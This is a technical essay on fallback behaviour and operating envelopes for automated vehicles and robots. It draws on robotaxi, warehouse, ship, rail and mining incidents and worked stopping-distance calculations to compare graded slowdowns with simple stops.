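| California hearing, 2024 | A car drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop | Missed exit |
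| California hearing, 2024 | A car dragged a pedestrian | Wrong fallback |
| Austin, 2024 | Cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp | Harmful stop |
| Delivery robot, 2025 | The robot blocked a fire engine | Harmful stop |
| Austin, 2026 | A car stopped near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew | Harmful stop |

In seven of the 11 reports, the problem was a stationary machine. In the other four, a car moved when it should have stayed still or kept out of an area. A rule that made cars more likely to keep driving might have prevented some of the seven incidents and made the other four worse.

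#### The pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which caused the car to move out of the traffic lane.

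The car had detected that something was wrong, but it chose the wrong fallback. Pulling over to the kerb is normally better than stopping in a traffic lane, but not while a person is under the car. A system that ranks stopping places must check before each movement that the path is clear, including beneath the vehicle. If the car cannot confirm this after a collision, it should stay where it is until someone has looked.

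Tandon and colleagues also describe a pedestrian pinned under a tyre, probably in the same accident, and say that a sudden stop caused more harm. According to the recall notice, however, the additional harm came from the vehicle moving again after it had stopped.

#### The power cut of December 2025

When the power failed in parts of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed.

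The same delay can arise in any fleet that shares a small support team. Suppose 100 cars share 20 staff, who can each answer two requests a minute. If each car asks once every five minutes, the staff are busy half the time. If every signal is dark and each car needs an answer after each minute of driving, the staff can give 40 answers a minute, or one per car every 2.5 minutes. Each car then waits at each junction for about 1.5 minutes, even though every car and staff member is working normally.

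This was mainly a harmful stop. It is cautious for a single car to wait for confirmation, but dozens waiting at once block junctions that other traffic needs to cross. The fleet as a whole had also left its operating envelope, because more cars needed help than its staff could serve. Under ISO 23793-1, a car that pauses inside its ODD is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the standard's requirements for the stopping position may not apply to such a wait. Tandon and colleagues report that human drivers had to swerve around automated cars that had stopped abruptly during a power outage.

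#### The events of 2026

Waymo cars were stranded again on 4 July 2026. A stranded car has already stopped, so the harm comes from the stop and how long it lasts, which is the third criterion in the hierarchy above.

In November 2026, flooding caused further stoppages. A car that stops before reaching deep water has detected that it is leaving its operating envelope, and the next problem is where it has stopped. If it fails to detect this and stops in the water, its passengers may need it to move when it no longer can.

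In the same month, there was a freeway ban in California and a recall over closed lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. If a car's ODD excludes such places, a car that drives into them has failed to detect that it is leaving its ODD. If the ODD includes them, the fault lies in ordinary driving, and a better ODD monitor would not catch it. The freeway ban narrows the operating envelope from outside by keeping cars off the roads where stopping in a lane is most dangerous, much as Kröger and Brettin suggest doing by design. It does not help with a flooded or closed city street.

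### People who need the car to move

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping has become the default because engineers assume that less movement means less risk. This holds for the car's own collisions as long as everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, but an ambulance crew in a blocked street cannot. After the 2026 Austin shooting, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital, emergency workers had to steer the stopped car out of the way themselves.

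Passengers also sometimes need the car to move. A car may stop correctly beside a dropped kerb, but a wheelchair user cannot get out there if construction equipment is blocking it. Moving a few metres would solve the problem, but the passenger needs a way to ask for that. A blind passenger may need sounds or vibrations just to find the car.

Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should recognise uniforms and hand signals, follow spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff. These abilities would help with many of the incidents in the table, including some of the missed exits. But a police officer may wave a car onto a pavement or through a flooded junction, where its own system is outside its ODD. If a remote driver takes over there and the link fails, the problem of the construction site recurs. A car that obeys gestures also has to distinguish police officers from other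 people in bright jackets.

Operators can answer that their cars injure far fewer people. Waymo found that over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Figures like these are strong evidence that cautious driving prevents collisions, but crash counts leave out patients whose ambulances are stuck behind a stationary robotaxi.

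The incident list, by contrast, includes the harm from stops but not the number of miles or trips driven, so it cannot show whether automated cars block emergency crews more often than human drivers do. Eleven reports over several years could be a small or a large number, depending on how many stops went unreported. Even if both sides are right, an operator does not have to give up the lower crash rate to let a fire engine through. Under the UN rules, the standard is a competent human driver, who would move aside for an ambulance.

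To compare the two kinds of harm, regulators would need to know how often vehicles stopped in traffic lanes per million miles, how long the stops lasted and whom they delayed. The UN rules may not produce these figures. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a working paper from two months before the rules were adopted, noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

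## Whether road practice works where people share the workspace

Road engineers have a detailed vocabulary for operating envelopes and a range of fallbacks between normal driving and a complete stop. Both depend on assumptions about roads. Some of these assumptions do not hold in a robot cell or a warehouse, and where one fails, the fallback has to change.

### Six assumptions behind road fallbacks

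#### People are normally outside the machine's path

Lanes and pavements mostly keep cars and pedestrians apart, and a fenced cell in automatic operation separates people from the robot more strictly than any road does. But workers who hand parts to a robot arm, or walk warehouse aisles where robots drive, are in the robots' path all day.

Robots in a shared workspace therefore cannot end their trip every time a person is in the way. Suppose 40 warehouse robots followed the rule in ISO 23793-1 and could not resume by themselves, each met someone ten times an hour, and each release took a minute of staff time. The site would need almost seven people to release robots. Stopping for people has to be part of ordinary operation, and only faults should need a manual release.

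The site can also influence where people walk. Belzile and colleagues assessed the risks of a small rover on a Montreal building site and listed "personnel arriving from all directions" as a separate hazard. Their remedy was a pedestrian circulation plan, which few road operators could impose on a city.

#### Exits from the envelope are rare

A car maker can accept a fallback that requires a recovery crew if it happens rarely enough. In a fenced cell, exits from the operating envelope come mainly from jams and repairs, so a manual reset is acceptable. In a warehouse, dust, patches of sunlight and moved landmarks can trigger fallbacks on every shift, so the usual fallback should involve little movement and let the robot resume by itself when a check of the cause allows it.

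#### A safer place to stop exists

A car in a traffic lane may have a hard shoulder a few metres away, but a robot arm bolted to the floor can only change its posture or put down its load. A truck on an open warehouse floor could drive on, but the next ten metres are usually no safer than where it is, and driving with a fault adds risk.

The exceptions, such as fire doors, ramps and junctions, are few and don't move, so the map of no-stopping places described earlier can replace most of the ranking used for road vehicles.

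#### Traffic follows behind

Unlike a fixed arm, a warehouse truck can have robots and forklifts following it. The second driver in the rear-end example above needed a gap of 20.8 m at 50 km/h. A forklift driver with the same reaction time of 1.5 seconds, following a truck at 2 m/s, needs only 3 m. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 0.6 m at the same speed, plus an allowance for worse brakes or a wet floor.

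A hard stop remains a reasonable fallback in a warehouse because the site can enforce safe following distances through its traffic rules and fleet manager, whereas a car maker cannot control how closely the driver behind follows.

#### Contact is always a failure

Power and force limiting gives a robot cell a fallback that a car lacks, because no car maker treats even light contact with pedestrians as acceptable. If the arm can no longer measure its distance from people, it can slow to a speed at which contact is acceptable and keep working, provided the integrator has measured the contact forces beforehand.

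Belzile and colleagues argue that this mode and the other collaborative modes in ISO/TS 15066 can be adapted for mobile robots. That may work for light robots, but a loaded pallet truck would have to keep to the 0.28 m/s calculated earlier, and it can also trap someone against a rack. For heavy trucks, designers should keep treating contact as a failure.

#### The people nearby have no training

Most people in a cell or warehouse receive some training, which can teach them to step aside for a truck or press its emergency stop. Visitors and contractors may not know how. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends awareness training for everyone on a mine site.

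Training helps less when a machine's state is hard to recognise. At a mine in Western Australia, a communications trailer failed and two driverless haul trucks stopped. Two operators went to recover them by hand, believing the trucks had lost their connection. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs.

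When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other moved out of the second truck's path.

The trucks should have been suspended before anyone approached, but they were in "exception" mode, from which they could resume by themselves. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them. WorkSafe Western Australia adds that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less alert to danger. A person approaching a stopped machine should therefore be able to lock it in that state with a key or button, without having to work out why it stopped.

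### One failing sensor in three settings

The table compares a car, the example truck and the example cell when dirt shortens the range at which they can detect people. The remaining range is 15 m for the car and 1 m each for the truck and the cell. The car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The truck reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m.

| | Car | Warehouse truck | Robot cell |
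|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before the fault | 50 km/h | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Distance needed at that speed | 23 m | 2.13 m | 1.86 m |
| Remaining range | 15 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Speed on contact if the machine does not slow down first | 35 km/h | 1.7 m/s | Up to 1 m/s |
| Response | Slow to 39 km/h | Slow to about 1.2 m/s | Stop |

The permitted speed v comes from setting the stopping distance equal to the remaining range:

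Car: 0.5v + v² / (2 × 6) = 15, so v = 10.7 m/s, or 39 km/h

Truck: 0.3v + v² / (2 × 1.5) + 0.2 = 1, so v = 1.16 m/s

No arm speed satisfies the separation formula in the cell. The formula requires 1.13 m even when the arm is stationary, because the person could walk and reach towards it before the system reacts.

The difference comes mainly from what each calculation assumes about people. The truck's calculation assumes that the person stands still. If the truck had to stop before it was reached by someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, it could drive at only 0.22 m/s with a range of 1 m. If the calculation also allowed 0.85 m for an outstretched arm, the truck could not move at all. A designer who copies a graded slowdown from a truck to a cell, or from a car to a truck, also copies its assumption about the person.

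#### What the response does to people nearby

For the car, slowing is much safer than stopping. The car slows by about 3.1 m/s, so a driver behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at the same rate ends up 4.7 m closer. The gap in the rear-end example was 13.9 m, so slowing would avoid the collision that followed a full stop.

Whether the truck slows or stops makes little difference at first to people nearby. It travels about 1.5 m while it reacts and brakes to 1.16 m/s, and it would move the same way over that distance if it were making a full stop, so someone standing 1 m ahead when the fault occurs is in equal danger either way. After that, slowing mainly saves time. A slowed truck takes 43 seconds to travel a 50 m aisle, compared with 25 at full speed, whereas a stopped truck blocks the aisle until someone comes.

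In a robot cell, stopping the arm protects the worker, and no traffic can run into it. The danger comes later, when someone enters the cell to clean the sensor and the arm could restart. If the application permits contact, the arm can carry on slowly until a planned break, so nobody has to go in while the work is half finished.

### Where other industries have adapted the road concept

#### Ships and their operators

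Ship designers have added the crew to the operating envelope. The shipping term "operational envelope" developed from the road ODD in J3016, according to *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020). *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) also specifies who controls each function under which conditions, and compares two time values.

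- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. It is roughly 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for a crew busy elsewhere.
- The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. If it controls several functions, the shortest deadline applies.

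The operator may leave the controls only while T_DL is longer than T_MR. If nobody has taken over by the deadline, the ship enters a minimum risk condition, for example by stopping and holding its position. Rødseth and colleagues avoid the term "safe state" because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may not have one.

A ship's remote operator has time to act as its fallback. Rødseth's *Who will be first* (2022) compares a ship that detects obstacles at 6,000 m and has a crew that reacts in 12 minutes with a car, for which the figures are 50 m and 2 seconds. The example truck, at 2 m/s, reaches the end of its 2.13 m protective field in about one second, so no remote operator can act as its fallback when a person is in the aisle.

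The two times are still useful for slower faults. A robot whose position estimate drifts out of tolerance in four seconds has to respond by itself, while one with half an hour of battery left can wait for a worker who needs five minutes to arrive. An engineer could add both times to each row of the warehouse envelope and see where the plan relies on someone who would arrive too late.

Rødseth and colleagues demonstrated their method on paper by reducing the 20 operations of a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway to six general use cases. If a new route stays within the conditions of these cases, the owner should not need to repeat the whole approval. Because this is only a worked design, it provides no evidence that a real crew would take over in time. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* proposes a refined envelope that also covers system configurations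 and the transitions between states.

#### Trains without a driver in the cab

Tonk, Boussif and colleagues wrote *Towards a Specified Operational Design Domain for a Safe Remote Driving of Trains*, a conference paper listed in RPS Online's *Technical Programme* (2021). Brettin and colleagues report that it applies two road concepts, Colwell's restricted domain and the "μ-ODD", to trains. A μ-ODD is a small part of the ODD with its own driving rules, such as driving more slowly on ice. The paper does not mention minimal risk manoeuvres, so it adapts the description of the envelope without the fallback.

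In *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024) tried to adapt the road standard ISO 34503 to railways and concluded that a direct transfer was not feasible. A train cannot steer around an obstacle and takes a long way to stop. Signalling normally keeps other trains off its section of track, and only trained staff drive. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon therefore kept some of the standard's attributes, redesigned or removed others, and added new ones for railways. They produced a set of terms and did not test a train.

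*Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 92 runs in which the Dutch railway operator NS tested remote driving on a real train between Hengelo and Enschede, at up to 125 km/h. The remote driver sat about 120 km away in Utrecht, and a safety driver on board could override every command. The safety driver intervened once for safety, over the recognition of a signal.

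If the connection failed for two seconds, the train applied its full service brake until it stopped. At top speed, it could travel 69 m before the brake came on. This fallback does not depend on the surroundings, much like the straight-line braking that Brettin and colleagues consider unsafe for a car with traffic behind it. Braking this way is easier to defend on a railway because the signalling protects the train from behind.

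The trial showed that the basic functions worked, but remote driving became impossible when a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test site overloaded the network. The runs totaled only about 18 hours of driving. Even with no dangerous failures, that would be too little to rule out a rate of one every six hours.

#### Mines with mixed traffic

Mines are closer to warehouses, because heavy driverless vehicles share roads with vehicles that people drive. BSI's mining safety standard, *Earth-moving machinery and mining. Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety*, describes the envelope as the "defined functional environments" in which machines can be used safely. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends separating driverless fleets from manned operations where possible and stopping work in adverse weather. Both measures leave a truck with fewer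 conditions to monitor.

Road practices work only if the operating envelope in the software matches the physical site. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision in which a driverless truck turned at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the road. The truck detected an oncoming water cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid it. The cart's driver received minor injuries. The cart had a display showing the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. As in the pallet accident of 2019, a change to the map had altered the traffic, and not enough had been done on site to account for it.

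*BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* describes a different problem with rain. In March 2019, two driverless trucks travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h lost traction and collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine. Nobody was working nearby and nobody was hurt. If BHP's explanation is right, the trucks had left the conditions under which they could stop and steer, which is the wet-aisle problem on a much larger scale. Keeping people out of the area protected them even though the trucks lost control.

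In a simulation in *Safety Assessment for the Implementation of Autonomous Haulage Systems*, collisions fell as the number of driverless trucks rose, and busy intersections were the main danger points. This result depends on the behaviour the modellers assigned to each kind of driver, so it is weak evidence about a particular mine and even weaker evidence about a warehouse full of people on foot.

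Researchers in Aachen are still developing a safety concept for mixed traffic that relies heavily on sensors. Ede, Pekarski and colleagues write in *Safety Requirements for Mixed-Traffic Operation of Autonomous Haulage Systems in Surface Mining* that nobody yet fully understands how harsh mine conditions affect sensors. They have put sensors on a fixed stand in a quartz sand pit to observe them all year round. A warehouse operator could do the same with a scanner in the dustiest aisle before setting any limits.

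### Common language and graded fallbacks, or a simple stop

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* argues for using the ODD in rail, logistics and mobile robotics as well as on roads. Machines with a narrow envelope, such as a driverless metro or a robot in a safety cage, can already be highly automated. Machines in open environments usually need more supervision or have to move very slowly. The institute develops such envelopes for industrial customers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the practical benefit is plausible. For example, a warehouse that buys trucks from three makers could compare their limits line by line.

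The railway example suggests how much rewriting this would take. A warehouse version of ISO 34503 could keep illumination, surfaces and radio links, and drop most of the road layout. It would need more detail on loads, the number of robots in a zone and the training of the people present. Without that detail, the list would look complete to a road engineer but omit several conditions that a truck's stop depends on.

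There is also a safety argument for graded fallbacks. Negri treats a robot that cannot move as a hazard that could cause injury as well as lost work, and therefore classes a stop that lasts too long because the software has misidentified an object as an unsafe action. A robot that slows down instead of stopping keeps the aisle clear.

The argument against importing the extra states is that each needs its own rules for entering and leaving it. In Negri's analysis, another unsafe action is for a robot to resume when its confidence recovers while a person is still 0.8 m away. A similar mistake was possible with the haul trucks, because people could approach them in one kind of stop but not in another. A stop that always needs a reset avoids this but makes more work for the staff.

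Negri's targets show why the simple stop has to remain. At least 95% of safety interventions should be effective, and fewer than 2% should create a new hazard. A fleet that made 1,000 interventions a day could meet both targets with 50 ineffective interventions and 19 that created new hazards. That may be tolerable for a layer that slows robots early, but not for the last protection between a truck and a person.

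The shared vocabulary also carries a less obvious risk. A supplier could say that a truck's fallback reaches a "minimal risk condition" without giving a stopping distance or performance level, leaving the buyer without two figures that machinery practice already provides. The evidence supports borrowing the road's method of describing conditions and adding graded responses that act before the protective stop. It does not support relaxing the stop itself, since none of the ship, train or mine projects measured whether a graded fallback protects people on foot better.

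### What cars could take from machinery

Railways have long combined a moving vehicle with a separate stopping system. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon describe train control systems that brake automatically if a driver ignores a signal. In the Dutch trial, Braakman and colleagues left the wiring of the emergency brake unchanged and checked it after every change to the circuits or control software, so the remote-driving equipment could fail without disabling the brake.

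A car could have an equally independent brake, but no signalling system would keep the vehicle behind at a distance. The brake would be most useful at low speeds, as in depots and car parks, where a sudden stop does little harm. From 10 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 0.64 m once the brakes engage. At motorway speed, the fallback has to steer and find a place to stop, so it needs sensors and software that interpret the road. Engineers can calculate how often a simple brake circuit will fail dangerously, but it is harder to calculate how often that software will misjudge a gap in traffic.

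This suggests dividing the fallback into two parts. A small, separately rated part could brake the car and hold it still, while a more complex part chooses where to go. Brettin and colleagues' dedicated fallback system would need both. ISO 23793-1 rules out a dedicated system, so a manufacturer who built one would have to justify it in the safety case without that standard's support.

The restart interlock may be easier to transfer than the stop. After any impact above a set force, a circuit could hold a car's brakes until someone has checked around and beneath the car, much as an interlock keeps a robot cell from restarting after contact. The circuit would not need to classify the impact, which the Cruise robotaxi's software did incorrectly.

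Such an interlock would sometimes hold a car in a bad place, for example on a level crossing after a minor bump. It would need a release that passengers or emergency crews could use on the spot, and false triggers would have to be rare enough that nobody was tempted to disable it. Designers could test both with recorded impacts, potholes and kerb strikes before fitting the interlock to a road car.
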